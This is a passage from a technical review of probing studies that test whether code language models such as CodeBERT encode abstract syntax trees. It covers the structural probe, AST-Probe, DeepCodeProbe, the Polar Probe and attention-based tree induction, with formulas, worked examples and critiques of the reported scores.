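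The baseline for these results is about 0.60, the score of the static embeddings. A probe that scores 0.85 has covered a bit more than half of the range between that baseline and a perfect ranking.

### How much error a rank correlation allows

Even a perfect ranking does not guarantee the right tree. In `return not x.y()`, the true path distances are 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a probe predicted 1, 3, 6 and 9 instead, the order would be unchanged, so every rank correlation would be exactly 1.

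With the correct depths of 2 for `not` and 4 for `x`, the ancestor formula uses the true distance of 4 to place their lowest common ancestor at depth (2 + 4 − 4)/2 = 1, which is the node for the `not` expression. The predicted distance of 6 places it at depth 0, the root. The rebuilt tree then has no node that spans `not x.y()`, although the probe has a perfect score.

The training loss penalises wrong distances, so real predictions are probably closer to the right scale than these. But Wan and colleagues did not report the average error in edges, which would have shown whether they are. They also did not report the map's number of dimensions, which limits how accurately it can represent a long program.

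The length range is another weakness. Hewitt and Manning chose 5 to 50 words to exclude very simple sentences and very long ones, which are rare in their data. A ten-line function can easily have more than 50 tokens, so the same range would exclude much of the deeply nested code.

Wan and colleagues did not rebuild any trees from the probe's predictions. They derived trees in another experiment, but from untrained distances between hidden states or attention weights. Hewitt and Manning's edge count has no direct equivalent here because no two leaves of an AST share an edge.

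A correlation of 0.85 is evidence that CodeBERT's hidden states roughly order tokens by their distance in the tree. Wan and colleagues conclude that "all pairs of words know their syntactic distance", which is a much stronger claim because it requires every pair to have the right distance. Hewitt and Manning use nearly the same words for the strict hypothesis that their probe is designed to test.

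### Depth of a snippet and depth of a token

Rebuilding an AST from distances also requires the depth of each token. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe would supply it, but none of the main probing studies of code models, from Karmakar and Robbes to Hernández López and colleagues, trained one. The nearest results come from *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022). Two of its eight tasks concern the tree, and both use 10,000 Java functions and methods with comments removed.

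One of these tasks is to predict the "AST depth" of a whole snippet. Troshin and Chirkova average the hidden states of all the snippet's subwords and fit a linear regression from this average to the depth. Their baseline, a regression on the number of tokens alone, does better than always guessing the median depth, since long functions tend to have deep trees.

All the pretrained models beat this baseline. CodeT5 and PLBART, an encoder-decoder model trained on Java and Python, were off by 0.82 to 0.87 levels on average, depending on model size and whether the hidden states came from the encoder or the decoder.

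The depth of a snippet is the depth of its deepest token, a single number for the whole tree. In the running example it is 3, but we can't tell from this which tokens are at depth 3 or whether `break` is at 1, 2 or 3. The averaging also removes any direct record of which vector belonged to which token. A probe could do well by detecting constructs that tend to be deeply nested, without any information about where they are in the snippet. The ancestor formula can't use such a prediction.

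The other task, "token path type", concerns single tokens. The probe receives one token's hidden state and predicts the route from the root to that token. For instance, the route [1, 2, 1] goes to the root's first child, then to that node's second child, then to that node's first child. The number of steps equals the token's depth, which is 3 here, so a correct prediction also gives the depth.

The probe was wrong for only 1.1 per cent of the tokens with PLBART's encoder and 1.3 per cent with CodeT5's encoder, but 3.6 per cent with CodeT5's decoder. Every pretrained model beat the baseline, which always predicts the most frequent route for a given subword. BERT, which was trained on English, did worse than the code models on both tasks, although it beat CodeBERT in Karmakar and Robbes's node tagging.

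However, Troshin and Chirkova kept only the tokens on the 15 most frequent routes. The number of possible routes grows quickly with depth, so the frequent ones are probably short and lead to parts that appear in the same place in most Java methods, such as the return type, the name and the opening bracket of the parameter list. A token's position in the text would be a strong clue to these parts, and the baseline has no access to position. An error of about 1 per cent on such tokens is therefore very weak evidence of how large the error would be for an expression inside three nested loops.

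To get some idea of where the information comes from, Troshin and Chirkova masked punctuation, keywords or identifier names in the code before running it through PLBART. Masking punctuation reduced performance most in almost every task and brought PLBART down to about the level of BERT or below. Masking keywords or names had little effect, except in predicting a variable's name.

In Java, brackets and braces mark much of the nesting, so a model could estimate depth fairly well by counting the open ones. That would be part of parsing, but much less than recovering a full tree. Comparing the effects of hiding punctuation and hiding keywords is also a bit unfair, because punctuation makes up far more of a Java method, so hiding it removes more of the input.

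When Troshin and Chirkova replaced the linear probe with a more powerful three-layer network, the results for depth and routes stayed about the same. The limits of a linear map therefore probably don't explain the scores on these two tasks.

### Whether path distance is the right target

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, reject the approach altogether. They argue that it assumes that closely related syntax elements are few edges apart in the AST, and that elements few edges apart have vectors that are close together. They consider both assumptions unreliable and give a counterexample to each.

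Distances between CodeBERT's vectors do not always match distances in the syntax tree. In one example function, an if condition contains the variables `a` and `b`, and a later return statement contains `a` again. In the tree, the `a` in the condition is 2 edges from `b` and 4 edges from the other `a`. But its CodeBERT vector is farther from the vector for `b` (85.45) than from the vector for the other `a` (65.78).

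These are distances between raw hidden states, which the structural probe doesn't use. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a part $u$ for the identifier and a part $t$ for the place in the tree, in perpendicular directions. Then

$$\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2 = \lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2+\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert^2.$$

The identifier term is zero for the two occurrences of `a`, so they are close wherever they appear in the tree. A matrix $B$ that removes $u$ leaves only the tree term, so the distances can then be in the right order. Real hidden states may not separate identifier and tree information so neatly, and a probe's score measures how nearly they do. The example would be evidence against the probe only if its distances were measured after applying a trained map.

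Results on English partly support this reply. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested BERT-large and two models of 7 billion parameters, and found that trained probes identified syntactic links far more accurately than raw distances did. But the advantage disappeared for links at a depth of about 10. The probes also favoured words that were close together in the sentence, and separating subject and verb by three words lowered accuracy by 0.4. Wan and colleagues did not break down their scores by depth or by separation in the text, so their averages could hide the same weaknesses.

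Ma and colleagues also argue that distances in a 768-dimensional space are unreliable and that AST distances belong to a low-dimensional space. The second claim is wrong, because representing the exact distances between $n$ leaves requires $n-1$ dimensions.

Their objection to edge counts is stronger. In their example, a function's parameter `b` is 4 edges from both the parameter `c` and the `return` keyword in the last statement. Most programmers would call two parameters of the same function more closely related than a parameter and a `return`. `return not x.y()` has the same problem, since `y` is further from the bracket of its own call than `return` is from `not`.

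This problem is in the targets, so a learned map can't fix it. Correlation with path distances has the same problem, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean 85 per cent agreement about which tokens form a unit.

Exact path distances between the leaves of an AST, together with the leaves' depths, determine the tree's whole shape. This contradicts Ma and colleagues' claim that the AST cannot be recovered even from the distances between all nodes. Their criticism does hold for the way Wan and colleagues used the distances, which was to rank them.

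As an alternative, Ma and colleagues split each AST into small subtrees and trained a classifier to predict whether two nodes belong to the same one. They tested this on Java and C/C++ programs with seven models, including CodeBERT, CodeT5 and the much larger StarCoder. The four smaller models scored above 0.7 at several layers on Matthews correlation, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

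This avoids edge counts, but each pair's yes-or-no answer depends on how one divides the tree, and the answers don't include how the subtrees fit together. The classifier is also a neural network with its own trainable attention over each node's tokens, so it may learn some of the structure itself.

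## How AST-Probe predicts tree shape and node labels

AST-Probe outputs a complete AST, whereas the structural probe produces only distances between tokens. AST-Probe predicts three lists from the hidden states of one layer, and a procedure with no trained parts converts them into a tree with a label on every internal node. Hernández López and colleagues designed the lists so that a tree can be converted to them and back without losing information.

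### Making the tree binary

AST-Probe converts the AST into a binary tree because syntactic distances describe only binary trees. The conversion merges each chain of single children into one node, such as expression_statement-assignment, and splits nodes with more than two children by adding ∅ nodes. The first child stays where it is and the others move under the ∅ node. If the ∅ node has more than two children, it splits the same way.

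A chain of single children can also end in a token, as `break_statement` does. The conversion then removes the chain from the tree and stores its names on the token as a "unary label". The token `break` becomes a direct child of the block, with the unary label `break_statement`.

The labels record each of these changes, so the changes are easy to reverse, but the conversion makes prediction harder. Merging increases the number of labels, since the probe needs separate ones for expression_statement-assignment and expression_statement-call. The probe also can't predict a chain that is missing from its list of labels.

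Flat code also produces a tall binary tree. A Python list of 50 numbers has 101 tokens, counting the brackets and commas, all children of one AST node of height 1. In the binary tree, this node has height 100, with a chain of 99 empty nodes below it. The probe has to rank the gaps between these tokens in decreasing order from left to right, even though the tokens all have the same parent in the AST.

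### The lists d, c and u

A binary tree with $n$ tokens has $n-1$ internal nodes, one for each gap between adjacent tokens. Each internal node is the lowest common ancestor of the two tokens beside its gap, so two lists with one entry per gap can record every node's height and name. The list $d$ holds the heights, which serve as syntactic distances, and $c$ holds the names.

| Gap | $d$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
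| `selected` / `=` | 2 | expression_statement-assignment |
| `=` / `element` | 1 | ∅ |
| `element` / `break` | 3 | block |

The third list, $u$, holds each token's unary label, or ∅ if the token has none. In this example, $u$ is (∅, ∅, ∅, break_statement). For a program of 100 tokens, the three lists have 298 entries in total.

A short recursive algorithm produces the lists. At a leaf, $d$ and $c$ are empty and the height is 0. At an internal node, the algorithm first processes the left and right subtrees, then sets the node's height to one more than the larger of their heights. It joins the results in the order of the text:

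$$d = d_{\text{left}},\ h,\ d_{\text{right}} \qquad\qquad c = c_{\text{left}},\ \text{name},\ c_{\text{right}}.$$

The version that Hernández López and colleagues print has a small mistake in the second line, which gives the right subtree's distances instead of its names.

The order of entries in $d$ matters because each entry's position identifies its gap. *DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) reprints the algorithm with each node's height before both of its subtrees, which gives $d$ = (3, 2, 1) for the running example. Read as a list of gaps, this puts the first split after `selected`, and no node spans the assignment.

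### The syntactic subspace

Like the structural probe, AST-Probe multiplies each hidden state by a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows. It also pushes the rows of $B$ towards being perpendicular unit vectors, so that $BB^{\top}$ is close to the identity matrix. The map is then nearly a projection, which keeps the part of the hidden state that lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace and drops the rest. Hernández López and colleagues call this subspace the syntactic subspace.

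AST-Probe's projection can only keep or drop directions in the hidden states, so any distance in the syntactic subspace was already present there at the same scale. This makes AST-Probe a stricter test of how the model arranges its vectors than the structural probe, which can also stretch useful directions and shrink unhelpful ones.

Write $p_i = Bh_i$ for the projected vector of token $i$. The predicted syntactic distance at gap $i$ is the squared distance between the two projected vectors on either side:

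$$\hat d_i = \lVert p_{i+1}-p_i\rVert^2.$$

For the names, the probe learns one vector $v_a$ for each label $a$ that can appear in $c$, and one vector $w_b$ for each label $b$ that can appear in $u$. It scores the labels by dot products,

$$\text{score}_i(a) = v_a\cdot(p_{i+1}-p_i), \qquad \text{score}_i(b) = w_b\cdot p_i,$$

and picks the label with the highest score. Subtracting in the opposite order would only reverse the sign of every $v_a$.

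The length of the step from one token's vector to the next therefore gives the height of the two tokens' common ancestor, and the step's direction mostly determines that ancestor's label. In the running example, the longest step should be from `element` to `break` and should point in the direction for "block".

The probe predicts each label from the step between consecutive tokens' vectors, so it can label a flat list correctly only if those vectors move steadily in one direction. In the list of 50 numbers, every gap after the first has the label ∅, so each of those steps must score higher with $v_\varnothing$ than with any other label's vector. The sum of these steps, which runs from the first number to the closing bracket, must therefore advance along $v_\varnothing - v_a$ for every other label $a$. Position information in the hidden states could produce this movement even if they encoded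 no syntax.

With 768-dimensional hidden states and a 128-dimensional subspace, $B$ has 768 × 128 = 98,304 parameters. Each label adds 128 more, so the total is

$$98{,}304 + 128\,(|C|+|U|),$$

where $|C|$ and $|U|$ are the numbers of labels for $c$ and $u$. With 200 labels in all, this would be 123,904 parameters, about a thousandth of CodeBERT's 125 million.

As with the structural probe, each prediction uses the vectors of at most two tokens, so any information about the rest of the program must already be in those vectors.

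### Training

The loss for $d$ compares every pair of gaps in a program:

$$L_d = \sum_{i<j}\max\!\big(0,\ 1-\mathrm{sign}(d_i-d_j)\,(\hat d_i-\hat d_j)\big).$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if its predictions are in the right order and at least 1 apart. Suppose the probe predicts (1.3, 1.1, 2.9) for the running example, where the true values are (2, 1, 3). The order is right, so the rebuilt tree has the right shape. But the first two predictions differ by only 0.2, so this pair adds 0.8 to the loss. The predictions in the other two pairs are more than 1 apart, so those pairs add nothing.

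Two gaps may also have equal heights. The sign is then 0, and the pair adds

$$\max(0,\ 1-0) = 1$$

whatever the probe predicts. This constant has no gradient, so training neither pushes the two predictions together nor pulls them apart. The definition of syntactic distance requires equal values for equal heights, so the loss is weaker than the definition here.

This does not affect the tree. An ancestor is always higher than its descendants, so two nodes of equal height must be in different branches, and the splitting algorithm never compares values from different branches.

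For $c$ and $u$, the probe converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, and the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. The full loss adds a penalty that keeps $B$ close to a projection:

$$L = L_d+L_c+L_u+\lambda\,\lVert BB^{\top}-I\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 5.$$

Since all the terms share the same $B$, the probe has to find one subspace that works for both the shape and the names.

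Hernández López and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, layer and language, using 20,000 training snippets per language. They kept only snippets shorter than 512 tokens that tree-sitter could parse without syntax errors. The training and test sets therefore exclude broken or half-written code, which code models often receive in practice.

### From the predictions back to an AST

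The splitting algorithm rebuilds the tree from the predicted distances and gives each new node the name predicted for its gap. It then places each token's unary label above that token. Finally, it removes the ∅ nodes, attaches their children to the node above, and expands merged names such as expression_statement-assignment into chains of nodes.

The shape of the final AST therefore depends on the labels as well as the distances. If the probe gets every distance right but predicts ∅ for the gap between `selected` and `=`, the assignment node disappears and its three tokens become children of the block. If it predicts a real name where ∅ belongs, an extra node remains in the tree.

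Errors can also come from the order in which the conversion splits a node. Suppose the labels are all correct but the distances are (1, 2, 3) instead of (2, 1, 3). Inside the assignment, the algorithm now splits first before `element`, at the gap labelled ∅, and then between `selected` and `=`, at the gap labelled expression_statement-assignment. After it removes the ∅ node, the tree is:

```
block
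    expression_statement
        assignment
            selected
            =
    element
    break_statement
        break
```

The assignment is missing its right-hand side, although the three tokens were equal siblings in the AST and the order of the two splits between them was only a convention. So the ∅ label can undo an artificial split only if the probe follows the same convention. A model could represent the AST perfectly well without meeting this extra requirement.

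### How many dimensions the probe needs

Hernández López and colleagues also varied the size of the subspace from 8 to 512 dimensions. Scores were highest at 64 to 128 dimensions (8 to 17 per cent of the 768 available) and fell at larger sizes. They take this as a sign that code models use only a small part of their representation space to encode syntax.

The drop at larger sizes is weak evidence for that conclusion because the orthogonality penalty could cause it. With $k$ = 768, a matrix with perpendicular unit rows is only a rotation, so

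$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = \lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

for every pair of tokens. The predicted distances are then the raw distances between hidden states, and no amount of training can change them. At 512 dimensions, the probe can still discard 256 directions but has to keep all the others at full strength, including any that mainly record which identifier a token is.

This problem affects the distances but not the labels. A label vector can have a zero component in any direction that doesn't help, so a larger subspace can only make the labels easier to predict. If the penalty causes the drop, the drop should come mostly from badly placed splits. Training $B$ without the penalty would test this directly.

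Hewitt and Manning, whose probe can rescale directions, found no further gains beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, but they did not report a drop like AST-Probe's. They also found that ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large all needed about the same number of dimensions, although BERT-base has 768-dimensional hidden states and the other two have 1,024. This makes the percentage hard to interpret. If the number stays about the same as models get wider, it may depend more on the trees and the probe than on how much of a model's space encodes syntax.

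*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) separates the rotation from the rescaling. Any matrix can be written as $B = UDV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and $D$ rescales each coordinate. $U$ does not change distances, so the paper's probe omits it. The probe rotates the hidden state and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. AST-Probe is the special case in which $k$ of the scales are about 1 and the rest are 0.

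With free scales, the constraint cost nothing. On English dependency distances in BERT-large, the correlation was 0.842, against 0.843 for the ordinary structural probe. Most of the scales went to zero during training, which left 189 of the 1,024 dimensions. When Limisiewicz and Mareček added a penalty on the size of the scales, the probe used fewer dimensions but lost some accuracy:

| Penalty weight | Dimensions for distance | Correlation | Dimensions for depth | Correlation |
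|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | 0.842 | 137 | 0.858 |
| 0.005 | 76 | 0.835 | 26 | 0.856 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.784 | 2 | 0.832 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.746 | 1 | 0.822 |

The number of dimensions a probe needs depends on what it predicts and how much accuracy one is willing to lose. A single direction works surprisingly well for depth, while distance needs many more. Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained the probe on randomly generated trees unrelated to the sentences. It kept 399 dimensions, although its correlation was only 0.222. A probe may therefore use many dimensions to memorise its training data.

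AST-Probe needs few dimensions in principle. Encoding exact path distances between all $n$ tokens requires $n-1$ dimensions, but AST-Probe measures only the distances between neighbouring tokens. In a plane, we could give each label its own direction and place each token a step of length $\sqrt{d_i}$ from the previous one, in the direction for $c_i$. These steps encode all of $d$ and $c$ for a program of any length. Two more dimensions are enough for the unary labels, if the coordinates in those dimensions are small enough not to disturb the distances.

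Four dimensions could therefore hold the tree of any program. But the probe's scores kept improving from eight dimensions, the smallest size tested, up to at least 64, so the models evidently don't store the tree this compactly. The probe reaches its best scores with a projection onto 64 to 128 dimensions. The remaining dimensions may also contain syntax, since a model could hold the same information in several places.

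### DeepCodeProbe

Majdinasab and colleagues adapted the method to much smaller networks that detect duplicated code or summarize code. These networks take a syntax tree or a control-flow graph (a graph of which line can run after which) as part or all of their input. The probe therefore tests whether they retain the structure they are given, whereas CodeBERT would have to infer it from the text.

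They considered the binary tree too large for such networks, because the probe might have to predict more than 4,000 values from an input of only 128. They kept the names $d$, $c$ and $u$ but gave them new meanings. They numbered the nodes of the original tree level by level, from left to right. The list $d$ holds each node's number, $c$ holds the numbers of its children, and $u$ holds a code for its label.

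In the running example, the block is node 1, expression_statement is 2, break_statement is 3, the assignment is 4, `break` is 5, and the assignment's tokens are 6, 7 and 8. The entry in $c$ for the block is (2, 3), and the entry for the assignment is (6, 7, 8). The probe is now a network with one hidden layer that predicts the lists from the embeddings. It no longer measures distances between vectors, and the entries in $c$ are not syntactic distances.

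The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent. The last two columns come from a simpler version, in which the probe predicts only each node's type and whether it has children.

| Model | $d$ | $c$ | $u$ | Has children | Node type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN (C) | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 99.2 | 62.1 |
| AST-NN (Java) | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 97.5 | 61.3 |
| SummarizationTF (Java) | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 61.0 |
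| CodeSumDRL (Python) | 41.6 | 33.9 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 32.0 |
| FuncGNN (Java) | 43.4 | 98.5 | 39.3 | – | – |

Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that none of these models represents the full syntax of its language, but that some learn an abstraction good enough for their task. Making the models larger helped only a little. Increasing the size of CodeSumDRL's encoder from 512 to 1,024 raised accuracy on $d$ from 41.6 to 50.4 per cent, but at 4,096 accuracy fell to 43.7 per cent.

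The low scores are hard to interpret, however. In the algorithm for AST-NN, which first cuts the tree into one small tree per statement, $d$ is 1, 2, 3 and so on. A probe could get most of this list right by giving the same answer for every program, so an accuracy of 8 per cent suggests a problem with the probe or the scoring. The same algorithm fills $c$ with one flat list of the vocabulary codes of all the nodes below each statement. This list does not record which node is inside which, so we could not rebuild the tree from it, although Majdinasab and colleagues describe their conversion as reversible.

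The high scores have no baseline. In a control-flow graph, most lines lead to the next line, so a probe could predict many of FuncGNN's connections without using its embeddings. The 99.2 per cent for AST-NN is hard to interpret without knowing what share of nodes have children. Majdinasab and colleagues compared trained and untrained models only on how similar their embeddings of duplicated code are, and did not report how well the probe does on an untrained model.

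### The Polar Probe

AST-Probe predicts a node's name from the direction of the difference between two vectors. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) describes a later probe for English that uses direction in a similar way. It addresses a limitation of the structural probe, whose distances can show that "cat" and "chases" are linked, but not that "cat" is the subject, so the probe can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat".

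Their Polar Probe keeps the structural probe's loss and adds a second one for pairs of linked words. Write $s$ for the difference between the mapped vectors of two linked words. For every two links $s$ and $s'$, the second loss is

$$\big(\cos(s,s')-[\text{same type}]\big)^2,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the links have the same grammatical type and 0 otherwise. Training therefore pulls links of the same type into line and makes different types perpendicular. Averaging the links of each type gives a prototype, and a new link gets the type of the prototype it lines up with best. If it points the same way as the prototype, the first word governs the second, and if it points the opposite way, the second governs the first. In their 2025 paper, Diego-Simón and colleagues write this orientation into the loss as a factor of +1 or −1 for each link.

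On English web text, the Polar Probe found 70.2 per cent of links with the right type and direction in BERT-large, 62.9 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 60.6 per cent in Mistral-7B. For Llama-2-7B, the best size was again about 128 dimensions, or 3 per cent of the model's 4,096. The Polar Probe has no orthogonality penalty on its matrix, so a best size in this range does not depend on that penalty. The result also adds to the evidence that the best number of dimensions stays roughly constant, while the percentage varies with the model's width.

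To check how much of this comes from the probe, Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well the angle between two links predicts whether they are the same type, with chance at 50 per cent. The Polar Probe scored 95 per cent on trained models and 50 per cent on a randomly initialised one. However, the hidden states scored 80 per cent without any probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is because words of the same class cluster together, so the step from a noun to a verb points in roughly the same direction in any sentence.

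The same shortcut exists in code. The vector for `=` is probably in a similar place in most programs, and so are the vectors for many variable names, so the direction from a name to `=` may be consistent even in static embeddings. AST-Probe could then learn to associate this direction with assignment. Its label for the gap between the two tokens would often be right even if the model did not encode where the assignment ends.

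## How closely the rebuilt trees match the real ones

AST-Probe outputs the same kind of tree as the parser, so the two trees can be compared node by node. Wan and colleagues also rebuilt trees, but without training a probe. The two groups' F1 scores measure different things.

### Scoring a tree by its constituents

Hernández López and colleagues borrow their score from research on parsers for English. They turn every internal node into a constituent, which is the node's label together with the first and last tokens that it spans. The running example has four:

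- block, from `selected` to `break`
- expression_statement, from `selected` to `element`
- assignment, from `selected` to `element`
- break_statement, from `break` to `break`

A predicted constituent is correct if the real tree has one with the same label, first token and last token. Precision is the share of predicted constituents that are correct, and recall is the share of real constituents that the prediction contains. Constituent F1 is their harmonic mean:

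$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Hernández López and colleagues illustrate this with a prediction that has three constituents. It gets block and expression_statement right, but it has augmented_assignment, the node for statements such as `c += 1`, where the real tree has assignment, and it leaves out break_statement. Precision is 2/3 because two of the three predicted constituents are correct, and recall is 2/4 because the real tree has four. F1 is therefore 4/7, or about 0.57.

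### AST-Probe's scores

The table gives each model's constituent F1 at its best layer. For the baselines in the first two rows, Hernández López and colleagues trained the same probe on CodeBERT's static embeddings and on those embeddings after passing them through layers with random weights.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| Random layers | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |
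| CodeBERTa | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 |
| RoBERTa (English) | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |
| CodeT5 | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CodeBERT | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 |

Every pretrained model scores far above both baselines in every language. GraphCodeBERT scores highest in all three, but it leads CodeBERT by only 0.001 to 0.008, and Hernández López and colleagues don't claim that it is really better. CodeBERT has a larger lead over RoBERTa, 0.05 to 0.07. Since CodeBERT started from RoBERTa's weights, this is roughly what the further training on code added.

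All the models score highest in Go, but so do the baselines, which score about 0.1 higher in Go than in Python. Go's trees are probably just easier to predict.

For GraphCodeBERT in Python, precision is 0.747 and recall is 0.765, so about a quarter of the constituents in the rebuilt trees are wrong and slightly less than a quarter of the real ones are missing. The real trees are the output of the parser tree-sitter, which would therefore score exactly 1 on both measures. The probe is useless for parsing code, and its score matters only as a measure of what the hidden states contain.

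Recall is higher than precision in every row, so the rebuilt trees tend to have too many nodes. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of the excess, which is about 2 per cent for GraphCodeBERT in Python and about 23 per cent for the two baselines. Besides putting nodes in the wrong places, the baselines therefore predict ∅ too rarely or predict chains of nodes that are too long.

Hernández López and colleagues also draw the trees rebuilt from GraphCodeBERT and from the random layers for one simple Python snippet. GraphCodeBERT's tree has perfect precision, so its only errors are omissions, while the tree from the random layers has mistakes even though the code is simple. GraphCodeBERT's precision on this one snippet is well above its average.

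### Different errors with similar scores

AST-Probe could get every syntactic distance right and still output the tree in the example with an F1 of 0.57, if it chose the wrong label for the assignment and no unary label for `break`. If the labels are ignored, all three predicted spans are correct and one of the four real spans is missing, which gives an F1 of 0.86.

A prediction can also have every label right but the distances wrong. The table compares two such predictions with the previous one, all for the same code.

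| Error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name for the assignment, no break_statement | 2/3 | 2/4 | 0.57 |
| Distances (1, 2, 3), so the assignment loses `element` | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Distances (3.5, 1, 3), so the first split comes after `selected` | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |

The first two scores are close, although confusing `=` with `+=` is a much smaller error than losing the right-hand side of an assignment. In the last row, a single distance that is too large makes three of the four constituents wrong. An F1 of 0.75 could therefore come from many small labeling mistakes or from a few badly placed splits. Reporting unlabeled F1 alongside the ordinary score would have distinguished the two.

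F1 also gives every node the same weight, so a pair of empty brackets counts as much as an 80-token loop body. Trees have many more small nodes than large ones, and a probe can often guess the small ones, such as break_statement, from one or two familiar tokens. AST-Probe may find nearly all of the small constituents and miss most of the large ones, which would be a much weaker result than the average suggests.

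Hernández López and colleagues also don't report how many trees are entirely correct. If errors were independent and each constituent had a 76 per cent chance of being found, the probe would find every constituent of a ten-node tree about 7 per cent of the time, and almost never every constituent of a 50-node tree. Real errors come in clusters, as in the last row of the table, so the true rates of entirely correct trees are probably higher. But the rebuilt trees for most longer functions very likely contain at least one error.

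The average also seems to give short functions extra weight. In all 21 rows of the results table, the reported F1 is slightly lower than the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall, which is what happens when researchers compute F1 for each program and average the scores instead of pooling all the constituents. With that method, a three-line function counts as much as a 60-line one. If long functions are harder, the probe gets a smaller share of all constituents right than the table suggests.

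Hernández López and colleagues also do not break down the results by type of construct. They acknowledge this and suggest that future work measure which parts of the tree the probe fails to predict. It would help to know, for example, whether the errors are mostly in expressions, where operators and brackets determine the grouping, or in nested blocks, which in Python depend on indentation.

There is also no baseline that ignores the code. One such baseline would build a right-branching tree by splitting off the first token, then the next, and so on, and take the labels from the probe as usual. The static embeddings may do no better than this, and in Wan and colleagues' experiment they did worse.

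### Building trees without training a probe

Wan and colleagues tested whether they could recover a syntax tree from a code model's internal values without any training on trees. They used a fixed formula to compute a number for each pair of adjacent tokens, then applied the same splitting algorithm as AST-Probe. Unlike AST-Probe, their method has no trained probe that could have learned to parse.

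Wan and colleagues tried two kinds of input, hidden states and attention. For the hidden states, they measured the distance between neighbouring vectors, either as a straight line or as the sum of the differences in each coordinate. For attention, they used the weights from CodeBERT's 12 layers, each of which has 12 attention heads. Each head gives every token a set of weights over all the tokens, which add up to 1. Wan and colleagues assume that two neighbouring tokens belong together if their weights are distributed in the same way.

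To compare two sets of weights $P$ and $Q$, they used the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances, two standard measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The Hellinger distance is

$$\mathrm{HEL}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_{i}\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the running example, if `=` and `element` both spread their attention evenly over the three tokens of the assignment and `break` attends only to itself, the distance is 0 between `=` and `element` and 1 between `element` and `break`. The first split then correctly comes before `break`.

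Wan and colleagues also noticed that ASTs tend to be right-skewed, meaning that the larger part of a split is usually on the right. They therefore ran the experiment again with a bias towards such trees. It adds a share of the average distance $\bar d$ to each of the $m$ gaps, starting with all of it at the first gap and falling steadily to nothing at the last:

$$\hat d_i = d_i+\lambda\,\bar d\left(1-\frac{i-1}{m-1}\right), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

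(The formula that they print has $i-1$ in the denominator, so it divides by zero at the first gap and adds more to later gaps than to earlier ones. This version fits their description of a linear term that favours right-skewed trees.)

The bias can cause errors in short code. In the running example, it changes the correct distances from (2, 1, 3) to (4, 2, 3), so the first split comes after `selected`. In a long function, the bias barely changes between neighbouring gaps, so it mostly affects the choice between splits that are far apart.

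The table gives their results for Python, in per cent. The last six columns are for common types of node.

| Source of the tree | F1 | Parameters | Attribute | Argument | List | Assignment | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | 26.4 | 44.1 | 43.2 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 8.3 | 22.7 |
| Static embeddings | 19.1 | 11.7 | 25.5 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| CodeBERT | 45.4 | 41.0 | 66.7 | 88.4 | 56.9 | 70.5 | 66.1 |
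| GraphCodeBERT | 51.3 | 96.0 | 75.5 | 67.8 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| CodeBERT, with bias | 50.2 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT, with bias | 54.8 | 74.7 | 72.1 | 84.2 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 72.7 |

Random, balanced and left-branching trees scored 17 to 18 per cent. Right-branching trees, which are built without using the code, scored higher overall than the static embeddings from a model's vocabulary. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT scored well above both.

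The last six columns probably show recall, the share of real nodes of each type that appear in the rebuilt tree, although Wan and colleagues describe them as F1 scores. Calculating F1 for lists, for example, would require knowing how many predicted nodes were meant to be lists, but the nodes in the rebuilt trees have no labels.

Unlike AST-Probe's results, the columns give separate figures for different constructs, and these vary considerably. CodeBERT recovers 88 per cent of argument nodes but only 41 per cent of parameter nodes, fewer than the right-branching rule does. GraphCodeBERT recovers 96 per cent of parameter nodes, but its tree comes from a single attention head, while CodeBERT's comes from the average over a layer's heads, so the gap may be due more to the heads than to the models. With the bias, GraphCodeBERT's best tree also comes from an average, and the share of parameter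 nodes it recovers falls to 75 per cent.

For the same reason, the effect of the bias is hard to isolate. Wan and colleagues conclude from the gain of up to 5 points that the models don't capture the right-skewness of ASTs well. But the best trees with and without the bias come from different layers, and also from different distance functions (CodeBERT) or choices of heads (GraphCodeBERT). They also say that the bias made assignments worse, and suggest that assignments are not right-skewed. But the figure for assignments fell only for CodeBERT, and rose from 73 to 76 per cent for GraphCodeBERT.

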